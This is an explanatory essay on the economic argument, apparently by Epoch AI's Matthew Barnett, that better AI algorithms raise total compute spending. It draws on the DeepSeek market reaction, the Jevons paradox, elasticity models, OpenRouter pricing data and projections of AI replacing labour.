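# Epoch AI's argument that algorithmic progress raises compute spending

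## The DeepSeek sell-off and Epoch AI's reply

Algorithmic progress is improvement in the methods for building AI models that lets a model reach a given level of performance with less compute, meaning the computing work of training and running models and the chips that do it. Developers pay for compute by buying chips, building data centres or renting time on someone else's machines. Whether better methods lower or raise their total spending on compute is disputed. A developer whose next model needs a third of the chips could buy a third as many, or it could buy more than before because each chip now yields a better model or serves more customers.

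In January 2025, investors sold chip stocks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released capable, cheap models. Within weeks, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, replied in its newsletter with *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*.

### Two cheap models and a record loss

A model uses compute at two stages. In training, the developer runs large amounts of data through the model and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. In inference, the finished model answers requests, and the cost grows with the number of users. A Chinese hedge fund set up DeepSeek, whose models were cheap at both stages. Its general language model V3 came out in December 2024. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3 to work through problems in long written chains of reasoning, followed in January 2025. It matched o1, the reasoning model of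 the American lab OpenAI, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) presumes that it cost a fraction as much to develop. DeepSeek also planned to charge other firms less than a tenth of what the American lab Anthropic charged for its model Claude, according to the Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons*.

Northeastern Global News' *What is Jevons Paradox?* (2025) compared DeepSeek's $5.6 million in computing costs with roughly $100 million for OpenAI's latest chatbot. The comparison understates DeepSeek's spending, because the $5.6 million covers only V3's final training run and not the experiments that came before it. Epoch AI found, based on press reports, that experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

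On Monday 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, which designs the high-end chips that much of the AI industry runs on, closed 16.86% lower. The fall erased $589 billion of market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day, according to Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the US-listed shares of TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, fell more than 15%, and those of ASML, which supplies TSMC, nearly 8%. Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer, data-centre companies that depend on Nvidia's chips, each fell at least 8.7%, according to NBC DFW (2025). Axios' *The paradox at the heart of the AI debate* put the combined loss in energy stocks at more than $40 billion. The Dow Jones index of large American companies still closed higher, as Channels TV reported in *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600bn In Value As Chinese AI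 Firm Jolts Shares* (2025).

So the losses fell mostly on companies that sell compute or its inputs, which fits the inference commentators drew at the time that labs able to do more with less will buy fewer chips. But NBC DFW attributed the sell-off to fear of Chinese competition, and Daily Sabah's *Global selloff sheds $600B off Nvidia's value as DeepSeek jolts AI sector* (2025) attributed it to doubts about the high valuations of AI companies. Either worry could have lowered Nvidia's share price even if investors still expected it to sell as many chips. The panic was also short. By Tuesday Nvidia's shares were up nearly 6% in Frankfurt, and Northeastern Global News soon described investors' mood as "wait-and-see".

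### The Jevons reply

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave the best-known answer to the pessimists on the day of the crash. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote on social media, predicting that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient and accessible (quoted in Michigan Public, *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox*, 2025). In 1865, the English economist William Stanley Jevons had observed that demand for coal rose after James Watt introduced a steam engine that burned much less of it, because builders put the new engine to so many uses. Economists call the extra use that follows greater efficiency a rebound effect. A Jevons paradox is a rebound large enough to increase total use of the resource.

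Analysts at Bank of America used the same term that week in a note quoted by Fortune (2025), though they saw software companies as the main winners. Morgan Stanley's energy analysts saw "multiple indications" that the paradox applied to AI compute, and the New York University economist Nouriel Roubini expected demand for compute to increase massively, according to Axios. Nadella, at least, had a stake in the matter. Microsoft was due to report its quarterly results two days later and was certain to face questions about its AI spending. Michigan Public read his post as a message to investors not to worry.

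Nadella's forecast was also about the use of AI, which can rise sharply while spending on compute falls. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for each answer to a third. Total compute then rises only if customers request more than three times as many answers. If they request only twice as many, the developer needs a third less compute than before. Philip Hanser, an economics lecturer at Northeastern University, had the same doubt about energy. Hanser told Northeastern Global News that higher usage was certain to offset some of DeepSeek's savings, but did not know whether it would offset all of them.

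### Who wrote the Epoch AI piece

The Epoch AI piece agrees with Nadella about where demand is heading but rejects the analogy with coal, because the size of the rebound differs from one market to the next. Its author is evidently Matthew Barnett. The piece refers to an argument about automating remote work as its author's own, and Barnett made that argument in an earlier Epoch AI essay. That essay concluded that US GDP would very likely more than double if AI took over all the work people can do from home.

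Both appeared in Gradient Updates, a weekly newsletter that Epoch AI started in December 2024. In *Announcing Gradient Updates*, Erdil (2024) promised something less formal than a full-length paper. According to a standing notice on the *Gradient Updates* page, posts give their authors' views, which Epoch AI as a whole does not necessarily endorse. The prediction about compute spending is therefore Barnett's and not an institutional forecast.

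### The trend behind DeepSeek

Barnett first argues that DeepSeek had done nothing very unusual, because models had been getting cheaper to train for a decade and V3 continued that trend. Judging this claim requires a measure of how fast methods improve.

Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), define algorithmic efficiency by the compute budget that a developer needs to train a model of given performance, or to run it. Progress can thus lower either bill, though most measurements concern training. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, explains the measurement with a graph. Plot a model's capability against the compute that went into training it, and the result is a rising line. A better method shifts the line to the left, and the size of the shift is the efficiency gain. Someone who reads the graph horizontally sees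 the old capability at a lower cost. Someone who reads it vertically sees a higher capability at the old cost. Researchers capture the second reading with the term "effective compute":

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

After a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, a training run on 1,000 chips can do what used to take 3,000. The investors who sold Nvidia focused on getting the same performance from fewer chips, while Barnett expects labs to use the gain to get better performance from a given number of chips.

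Barnett bases the speed of the shift on an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of pretraining performance shrinks by a factor of about three each year. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The estimate matches the finding of a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which used data from 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, calls that paper the canonical work on the subject. At this rate, the same performance takes a ninth of the compute after two years and less than half a per cent after five. Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, amounts to a factor of only 1.4 a year.

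The threefold figure is less certain than the direction. Published estimates range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year, and Ho now calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" because labs seldom disclose how much compute they used and benchmarks go out of date too quickly to support long comparisons. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's estimate for models from 2023 to 2025, which also includes post-training, is 16-fold to 60-fold. Ho also suspects that much of the gain comes from better data, which would make "algorithmic" partly a misnomer.

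### Was V3 on the trend?

According to Barnett, DeepSeek trained V3 with about one-tenth of the compute of comparable models, and V3 performed as well as or better than Meta's Llama 3 405B. Training times support the one-tenth figure. V3's final run took 2.788 million chip-hours, compared with about 30.84 million for Meta's model, according to a later Epoch AI post on how fast algorithms can advance capabilities. The ratio is rough because DeepSeek used the H800, a variant of Nvidia's H100 chip for the Chinese market, while Meta used the H100.

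The fit with a threefold trend is looser than Barnett suggests. At that rate a tenfold saving represents about two years of progress, but Meta had released the 405-billion-parameter Llama in July 2024, only five months before V3. Meta may have used extra compute to make up for methods that were already behind the best of their day, which would make its model easy to beat on efficiency. Or the trend may be faster than threefold, as the later estimates imply; at Ho's tenfold rate, the saving represents one year of progress. Barnett's argument holds under either explanation, because it depends on methods improving fast, not on the exact rate.

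*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. Developers replaced an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and they later found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes improve efficiency more in larger training runs. In one comparison that Ho cites, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10<sup>15</sup> computing operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Since the compute budgets of notable models were growing about fourfold a year, much of the measured progress may have resulted from bigger budgets.

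That finding supports Barnett's argument in one respect, because developers who buy more chips gain more from methods that work best at large scale. It also weakens the evidence from past trends. If spending on compute produces measured algorithmic progress, the fact that both rose together cannot show that progress drove the spending. The finding is a long extrapolation from experiments with at most 10<sup>18</sup> operations to training runs of 10<sup>23</sup>, and Ho is unwilling to rely too heavily on a single paper.

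### The prediction and its condition

Barnett argues that algorithmic progress will probably increase spending on AI compute, both in real terms and as a share of GDP. This spending covers the chips that labs use to train models and the data centres from which they serve them. The claim about GDP is stronger, because compute spending that grows by 1% a year in an economy growing by 2% rises in real terms but shrinks as a share. Barnett is most confident about methods that improve the best models as well as making existing ones cheaper, and counts DeepSeek's main innovations among them.

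Barnett's prediction that spending on compute will rise depends on continued progress in deep learning, the training of large neural networks on which current AI rests. If deep learning is "hitting a wall", Barnett expects that labs would use better methods to build the same chatbots for less money, the chatbot market would become saturated, and total spending on compute would fall. In that case, Barnett would agree with the investors who sold Nvidia. But Barnett expects more compute and better algorithms to open new economic uses, such as AI agents able to do most remote work, and expects labs and investors to spend heavily to develop them.

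The argument has seven premises:

1. Algorithms keep improving quickly, and each improvement acts like a cut in the price of AI.
2. A lower price raises AI's share of total spending if buyers shift to it readily enough from other goods, which in economic terms requires an elasticity of substitution above one.
3. During the deep learning era, investment in AI compute has grown more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving.
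4. Better algorithms make large training runs more worthwhile, because a run of a given size yields a better model.
5. As AI gets cheaper and better, buyers move spending to it from other inputs, human labour above all.
6. AI can avoid the saturation that slowed earlier computing markets, because it can take over work across the economy.
7. Developers can keep scaling up compute until at least 2030, provided that investors are willing to pay for it.

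## When greater efficiency raises total spending

Barnett treats better algorithms as a cut in the price of AI. The effect on total spending therefore depends on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices, and a famous precedent from another market isn't enough to determine that.

### What the coal analogy leaves open

In the 1860s many people in Britain feared running out of coal. Optimists answered that steam engines were improving so fast that the coal would last. Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* (2025) explains why Jevons disagreed. More efficient engines made it cheaper to turn a factory's wheels, so owners would find more uses for them and might burn as much coal as before, or more. In a passage that the Kent Clark Center quotes, Jevons called it "a confusion of ideas" to equate the economical use of fuel with lower consumption. For AI, Digitopoly concludes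 only that chip use could plausibly rise or fall.

Barnett distrusts the analogy for two reasons. First, economists widely dispute that the paradox describes modern energy markets, where most empirical studies find a rebound too small to cancel the saving. Second, even a firm result for energy would not carry over to AI, because no economic law fixes the size of the rebound. For example, using water more efficiently has often raised total consumption, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly cut drivers' costs. Barnett gives no figures for either market, but the argument depends only on the two being different.

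Economists who commented in early 2025 were divided. Northeastern University (2025) quoted two of its own economists. Richeng Piao expected wider access to AI to increase chip sales, while Madhavi Venkatesan objected that talk of a Jevons paradox in AI ignored Jevons's subject, the exhaustion of a limited resource. According to the Kent Clark Center's commentary, the paradox can occur if demand is "highly price elastic", but it is questionable whether demand for AI would rise enough.

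### How strongly buyers must respond

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each one per cent fall in price. Suppose that algorithmic progress raises efficiency by a factor A, so that a given AI service needs only 1/A of the compute it needed before. If sellers pass the whole saving on, the price of the service also falls to 1/A of its old level. With a constant elasticity e, buyers then purchase A<sup>e</sup> times as much of the service. Multiplying the two effects gives the change in compute use:

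A<sup>e</sup> × 1/A = A<sup>e−1</sup>

Compute use rises if e is above one and falls if it is below one. A threefold gain in efficiency, about what Barnett expects in a year, has these effects:

| Elasticity (e) | AI services bought | Compute used |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.2 times as much | up 73% |
| 1 | 3 times as much | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times as much | down 42% |

The bottom row still shows a rebound. Compute would have fallen by 67% without any extra use, so buyers undo a little over a third of the saving. The Kent Clark Center's condition that demand be highly elastic is stricter than necessary. Any elasticity above one raises compute use, although an elasticity of 1.1 raises it by only 12% after a threefold efficiency gain.

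The formula assumes that sellers pass their savings on to buyers. If they kept all the savings as profit, prices and sales would stay the same and compute use would fall by two-thirds at any elasticity. Competition makes this less likely. The Kent Clark Center thought DeepSeek's success pointed to a much more competitive AI market, and worried that this would hurt tech companies' profits. The same competition would also lower prices, which would increase the rebound.

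The formula also holds the price of compute fixed, so spending changes in proportion to use. When chips are scarce, extra demand also raises their price, which changes the size of the effect on spending but not its direction. In the extreme case where nobody can supply more chips, an elasticity of 1.5 would raise compute spending by 44% instead of 73%, and all of the increase would come from higher chip prices.

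Treating elasticity as constant is a further simplification. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), which applies the same condition to spending on inference, defines elasticity at a single price and for very small changes. Elasticity can be quite different at another price. Suppose that buyers want 10 − p units of a service when it costs p dollars. A cut from $8 to $5 raises their total spending from $16 to $25, but a further cut to $2 returns it to $16. Demand for AI could likewise meet the condition for years and then stop meeting it, as Barnett thinks happened with earlier computers.

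### Dollars and shares of GDP

Barnett states the condition in terms of the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily buyers shift between AI and other goods when their relative price changes. The usual way to make this precise is a CES model, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". In its simplest form it divides everything people buy into AI and all other goods. Let p be the price of AI relative to other goods and s the elasticity of substitution. Buyers then choose quantities in the ratio

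AI quantity / other quantity = k × p<sup>−s</sup>

where k is a constant. Multiplying both sides by p turns quantities into spending:

AI spending / other spending = k × p<sup>1−s</sup>

If s is above one, a lower price raises AI's share of spending, and Barnett calls AI a gross substitute. If s is below one, buyers spend the savings from cheaper AI on other things, and AI is a gross complement. When the price falls by two-thirds, the spending ratio rises by 73% at s = 1.5 and falls by 42% at s = 0.5.

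These are the same percentages as in the table, and the two elasticities are closely related. If AI accounts for a share θ of total spending, then

e = s − θ(s − 1)

So e always lies between one and s, and it exceeds one exactly when s does. While AI's share of spending is small, e and s are almost equal: at s = 1.5 and a share of 1%, e is 1.495. If AI's share were half, e would be only 1.25, because there would be less other spending for AI to displace.

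The model determines AI's share of spending, but total spending on AI also depends on the size of the economy. Suppose s is a little below one and cheaper AI lowers its share of GDP from 2% to 1.8%. If cheaper AI also makes the economy 20% larger, spending on AI still rises by 8%. Barnett writes that companies would spend less on AI overall if it were a gross complement. AI's share of spending would fall in that case, but the total can still rise. In a growing economy, an s above one is enough for both of Barnett's predictions, but only the prediction about GDP share requires it.

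Economists who build such models usually have to assume a value for s. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives the same threshold for AI and human labour, with AI's share of income from the tasks they divide between them growing exactly when s is above one. Its baseline value of s is 2. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) calls the elasticity between AI and labour the pivotal parameter of its model, and cites an estimate by Oberfield and Raval of 0.5 to 0.7 for capital and labour in the United States. With those values, a threefold price cut would lower spending on AI relative to labour by 28% to 42%. But that estimate is for traditional capital. Most machines need workers to run them, whereas Barnett's argument depends on AI doing the work itself.

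### Measured elasticities

Most direct evidence on how AI buyers respond to prices comes from OpenRouter, an online marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Customers pay for each token, a small piece of text that a model processes or generates, and OpenRouter publishes prices and usage.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, compared models with different prices and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage, an elasticity of about 0.06. But more expensive models are often better, which attracts more users, so this comparison understates the effect of price alone.

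Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, accounted for differences in quality by studying open models. Developers publish the parameters of these models, so any company with enough chips can run them, and several may sell the same model on OpenRouter at different prices. Closed models cost nearly the same everywhere, which leaves few price differences to compare. Each of the 32,539 observations records how many tokens of one model one provider sold on one day. The economists also accounted for the provider's speed and how much text it let customers submit.

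Comparing all models on the same day gave an elasticity of 0.55. Allowing for lasting differences in quality between models raised it to 1.08. The study's preferred estimate, which also allows for daily swings in each model's popularity and the usual popularity of each provider that sells it, was 1.11. If that held for the whole market, a threefold efficiency gain would increase compute use by 13%. The standard error of 0.22 implies a range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so the data cannot establish that the elasticity exceeds one.

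Demirer and colleagues expect the elasticity for the whole market to be substantially lower than their single-provider estimate of 1.11. A provider that cuts its price wins customers from other providers of the same model, and the estimate includes those customers. When all providers cut their prices together, none wins customers from the others, so any increase has to come from new use. Suppose a 10% cut brings one provider 11% more tokens, but eight of those eleven points come from its rivals. The same cut across the market would then raise use by only about 3%, an elasticity of 0.3. Because the single-provider estimate is barely above one, Demirer and colleagues interpret it as evidence against a Jevons paradox in the short run. Even the 1.11 may overstate how much customers care about price, because many of them let OpenRouter's software choose a provider, and the software favours cheap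 ones.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) included closed models and used weekly data from August 2025 to February 2026. The posted price of a single model hardly ever changed, so Lisk grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and value products and tracked each group's average price. The average elasticity was 0.78, but a different assumption about the size of the market outside OpenRouter raised it to 1.10. Lisk's equation also implies that if all prices fell by 10%, use on OpenRouter would grow by only about 1%. This estimate depends even more on the assumed market size, and Lisk's method excludes any growth common to all products. Still, the estimate is consistent with the conclusion of Demirer and colleagues that the whole market responds much less to price than a single product does.

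In 2026, three of the four economists, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, published a version of their study in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Its abstract covers supply, prices, turnover and differences between models, but does not mention elasticities or the Jevons paradox. This omission is not a retraction, but the elasticities remain preliminary estimates from a working paper. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, still cites the working paper for these estimates.

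### Why the long run may differ

Demirer and colleagues leave open whether a Jevons paradox occurs over longer periods. Firms take time to decide whether to use language models and for what, so a price change may have little effect within days even if years of falling prices have a large one. Spending on language models has grown since 2023 while the price of a token fell by more than 90%, according to Fortune (2026), although many other things also changed in those years.

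Buyers can also respond by choosing better models. asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes a passage from the journal version in which the economists report that firms use falling prices to switch to more capable models, so the average price they pay per token stays fairly stable. An estimate that compares sellers of the same model misses this response. This response matters for Barnett's argument, which relies on demand for better AI as well as for more use of existing AI.

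Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, propose another reason for a stronger response in the long run. When inference gets cheaper, companies that build products on AI models redesign those products to use more inference. A customer-service program that used to call a model once per question might now have it search the company's records, draft an answer, check the draft and try again. Zhang and Zhang prove that under certain conditions such redesigns push the elasticity of demand for compute above one. Their simulations include only the mechanisms already in the equations, so they illustrate the theory but don't test it. How often firms redesign their products in this way, and how much compute it adds, are empirical questions.

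### The GPT-5.6 discounts

In the summer of 2026, OpenRouter customers saw much larger price cuts than everyday competition between providers brings. OpenAI had launched three GPT-5.6 models on 9 July: the cheap Luna, the mid-priced Terra and the top model Sol. From 27 July to 14 August, customers could buy Terra and Luna through OpenRouter at half price. On 30 July OpenAI also lowered its own list prices, by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna, which brought the total reductions to 60% for Terra and 90% for Luna. Sol stayed at full price.

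OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compared daily use during the promotion with daily use from 8 to 26 July. Tokens rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 1.1-fold for Sol. OpenRouter presented this as a case of the Jevons paradox, but a rise in tokens alone does not establish the paradox, because tokens correspond to the work done by Jevons's steam engines, not to the coal they burned.

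OpenRouter also set out to study total spending but gives no figure for it. Multiplying tokens by price gives an estimate. At the prices in force from 30 July, customers spent about 2.2 times as much on Terra as before (5.6 × 0.4) and 1.4 times as much on Luna (13.8 × 0.1). If customers kept the same mix of input and output, the true increases were somewhat larger, because both models cost more than this during the first three days. The implied elasticities are about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna.

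Only part of the price cut can have come from greater efficiency. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the lower list prices to years of improvements, including one that cut the cost of serving the model by 20% and another that made token generation over 15% more efficient. Together, those two would lower costs by about 30%, far less than Luna's 80% price cut, and OpenAI does not break down the rest. The half-price promotion saved no compute. It can show how buyers respond to a lower price, but any extra compute they used because of it was not a rebound from better algorithms.

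Terra's and Luna's elasticities are also figures for single products. The two models' combined share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, and about three-quarters of the gain came from other companies' models. Shares always add up to 100%, so this shift doesn't show whether total use grew. OpenRouter reports that use of rivals' models rose gently even as their share fell from 92.9% to 87.6%, which is possible only if the total grew by at least 6%. But OpenRouter was already growing fast before the promotion. In Lisk's data, its weekly tokens tripled in half a year, a pace that would add about 12% over the 19 days between the midpoints of the two periods.

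Growth in tokens need not mean growth in spending, either. If a rival charges $1 for a million input tokens and Luna charges a discounted 10 cents, a customer who moves a million tokens to Luna adds to its sales but reduces total spending by 90 cents. On Vercel, which also sells access to many models, customers nearly doubled their use of OpenAI's tokens between June and July 2026, but the value of those tokens at published prices rose by only about 15%, Peterson reports.

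When the promotion ended, the prices of Terra and Luna doubled. Over the next six days, daily token use of the two models was 1.38 times its level during the promotion. About 32% of the promotion's customers had stayed, and OpenRouter infers that they were much larger than the typical one. The higher price cannot explain the increase in use. More likely, large customers had built the new models into their products and kept expanding, which may also explain some of the growth during the promotion. Sol, which launched on the same day, is only a partial check on this, because it costs more and some of its users may have switched to the discounted models.

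## Why AI might not follow the path of earlier computing

Computers have been getting cheaper since the 1940s, and for decades buyers responded by spending more on them, as Barnett expects AI buyers to do. The economist William Nordhaus found that the inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, an average of about 36% a year. Spending on computers rose from a negligible part of the US economy in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, according to Barnett's piece for Epoch AI. The share fell after the dot-com boom ended, and by early 2025 all computing hardware accounted for only about 0.6% of GDP.

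Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's work and found that computing prices kept falling rapidly until the mid-2010s, when the decline slowed. Barnett concludes that computing was a gross substitute in its early decades and has since become a gross complement.

Buyers' behaviour may have changed only slightly. If the share was 0.01% in 1959, an elasticity of substitution of about 1.25 would bring it to 1% by 2000 at Nordhaus's average pace of price decline. If computing then became another thousand times cheaper, an elasticity of 0.93 would reduce the share to 0.6%. When prices fall this far, an elasticity only a little below one is enough to shrink the share noticeably. These figures are rough illustrations, and the true elasticity after 2000 may be closer to one, because the 1% share came at the peak of an investment boom.

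### Saturation

Barnett suggests that consumer markets for computing became saturated, citing mobile phones as an example. Before people had phones, spending had a lot of room to grow, and smartphones kept it growing by adding features. Once nearly everyone had a smartphone, cheaper phones no longer brought in many new buyers, and a second phone is of little use because people can only use one at a time.

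Coyle and Hampton's work points to another explanation. They asked why productivity growth had slowed despite cheap computing, and concluded that firms lacked the skills and organisation to use it well. Such firms might also stop buying more computers, even though profitable uses remained. They also cite a 2016 study by van Ark, which found that investment had slowed in hardware but grown in digital services, so some of the demand may have shifted to those services. If organisation was the obstacle, AI could face it too, but this would delay demand rather than permanently limit it.

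Demand for AI could saturate in the same way. Once nearly everyone had a good language model for routine tasks, halving the compute needed to run it would mainly reduce total compute use. Opening the new markets that Barnett expects requires better models, and labs would need a reason to keep paying for them.

### Better models for the same money

Barnett's reason is the performance effect, a term from Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021, because of cheaper chips and better algorithms. More people could therefore afford to train a program that good, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the access effect. The performance effect is that someone who still spent $1,000 could train a better program than before.

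The same algorithmic improvement lets small developers reach capabilities that only the largest could afford earlier, and lets the largest reach new ones. The largest gain little, however, when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the biggest spender can now do almost no better than everyone else.

Barnett argues that DeepSeek's main innovations in V3 have a strong performance effect. V3 contains many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Three changes made this design work better:

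- **Multi-head latent attention** compresses what the model stores about earlier text, which saves memory.
- **Shared experts** process every token, so the specialised experts don't each have to learn the same common patterns.
- **Load balancing without an auxiliary loss** spreads tokens evenly among the experts. Developers usually do this by adding a penalty to the training objective, the auxiliary loss, which can make the model worse at its main task. DeepSeek largely avoided the penalty.

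None of these three changes requires learning from a stronger model, so a frontier lab can adopt them all. Barnett expects them to improve performance even in training runs larger than any so far, which would make such runs more attractive than labs had planned for. Barnett gives no measurements at that scale, though.

Distillation, by contrast, trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Because the stronger model must already exist, distillation mostly widens access to its capabilities. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives scores for several smaller models distilled from R1. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, the largest distilled model 72.6%, and the smallest 28.9%.

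### How a lab might set its budget

A small model can illustrate how the performance effect changes spending. It is a simplification and not part of Barnett's piece. A lab spends C on compute for a training run, and its methods have efficiency A, so the run uses effective compute AC. The lab chooses C to maximise its profit:

k(AC)<sup>t</sup> − C

Here k measures how much money a better model brings in, and t, a number between 0 and 1, measures how quickly the returns to a larger run diminish. The lab should keep adding compute until one more dollar of it brings in exactly one more dollar. Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives

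C = (kt)<sup>1/(1−t)</sup> × A<sup>t/(1−t)</sup>

So the best budget grows in proportion to A<sup>t/(1−t)</sup>. If A triples, the budget triples at t = 0.5 and rises by 44% at t = 0.25. But a lab that only wants to match a fixed level of performance needs the same AC as before, so its budget falls to a third.

The budget rises at any t above zero because the model assumes that a better AI model is always worth more. In terms of the earlier elasticity condition, the formula gives the lab an elasticity of demand for effective compute of 1/(1−t), which is always above one. A lab that hits a performance ceiling is instead in the same position as the lab with a fixed target.

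Epoch AI built a much larger model of the same relationship. In *GATE* (2025), spending on software research makes every existing and future chip more productive, which lowers the price of effective compute. A single imaginary planner chooses how much to invest in compute to maximise the long-run value of consumption. Rapid expansion raises costs more than proportionally, which slows the response. Because there is only one planner, the model can't show how rivalry between labs would affect their investment.

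### Imitation and price wars

Competition could undermine the performance effect. Suppose a lab spends billions of dollars on a leading model. Within months, other developers copy its methods or train on its outputs, and sell something almost as good for much less. The lab has to cut its prices, never earns back the cost of training, and can't find investors for the next run. In the budget formula, imitation lowers k. At t = 0.5, the best budget is proportional to k<sup>2</sup>, so a threefold efficiency gain that also halved k would reduce spending by a quarter.

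The best reply is that imitators find it hard to catch up completely. Epoch AI concluded that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably could not close the gap. Several labs did release reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute. But the leaders can copy too, especially from rivals that publish their models. A follower also needs perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leaders keep improving during that time. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not removed their need for research.

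Distillation is the followers' most effective method. Epoch AI estimates that it reduces the compute they need several-fold, which is less than the tenfold gap, though the evidence is patchy. The leaders can limit distillation by withholding their strongest models or offering them only to selected customers.

The return on frontier training, however, depends on how many customers will pay extra for the best model available rather than settle for one that is six months old. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect a small lead to be worth a great deal where AI systems compete directly, as they might in trading or law. So far, imitation has not stopped labs from spending. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

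The objection also applies to only part of compute spending. Even if price wars made frontier training unprofitable, more developers could afford their own training runs, and lower prices would encourage customers to use more inference. Total spending could still rise if demand responded strongly enough.

### Could compute spending match the wage bill?

Barnett's case for very large growth in compute spending rests on the substitution effect, the shift of spending to AI from other inputs such as human labour. The extreme case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Barnett defines as technology able to replace human workers in all tasks, physical as well as digital. Employers would then have reason to spend at least as much on compute as they now spend on wages. Wages and other pay make up about 60% of US GDP and computing hardware about 0.6%, so compute spending could rise a hundredfold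 as a share of GDP. Barnett also expects AGI to speed up economic growth, which would make the rise in dollars even larger.

This calculation assumes that AI labour would cost about as much as the human labour it replaced. An employer would pay at most a worker's wage for an AI that does the same job, but competition between AI companies could push the price much lower. Replacing a $60,000 worker with a $6,000 AI system cuts spending on that job by 90%. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, a system that cost $60,000 would cost about $4,600 a year later.

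AI could stay as expensive as workers if chips were scarce, because employers would bid against each other for the limited supply. But lasting scarcity is doubtful. Epoch AI also projected that the chips now being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents worldwide if they run on cheap models, though such agents may be poor replacements for people.

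Lower prices would not necessarily defeat Barnett's argument, because firms would use more labour if it became cheaper. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital such as buildings and machines. If it is exactly one, labour keeps its 60% share at any price, and AI would receive all of it. The estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 cited in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* implies that the share would shrink. The table applies that estimate to an economy in which AI does all the work and all payments for AI go to compute:

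| Fall in the price of labour relative to capital | AI's share of GDP | Increase from 0.6% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 100-fold |
| 10-fold | 32–43% | 54- to 72-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 5–16% | 8- to 26-fold |

Even the bottom row is a large increase, so Barnett's prediction of an increase would hold even if price cuts made the hundredfold figure far too high. But the table applies the estimate well beyond the conditions in which economists measured it. Some of the money would also go to AI companies' profits and staff, and to robots for physical work.

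A more serious problem arises if AI can do only some tasks. Suppose a firm's AI writes a report in minutes, but a person still needs a day to check it. However cheap the writing becomes, the firm can't produce more reports than its staff can check, and most of its spending will go to staff. AI would then be a complement to labour, and its share of spending could fall as it got cheaper. The hundredfold figure therefore applies only if AI can take over whole jobs.

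### How much paid work AI can do

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid for, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Its 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI did at least as well.

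When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That is rapid progress towards the kind of AI that Barnett's argument requires. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the later Claude Fable 5.2 improves on earlier versions in coding, reasoning and vision, so the best score has probably risen since.

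However, a freelance project is easier to hand over than a job, because the client has already decided what is needed and written it down. For this reason, Brand and Burnham (2026) warned in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such tests would not imply that AI could automate whole digital professions.

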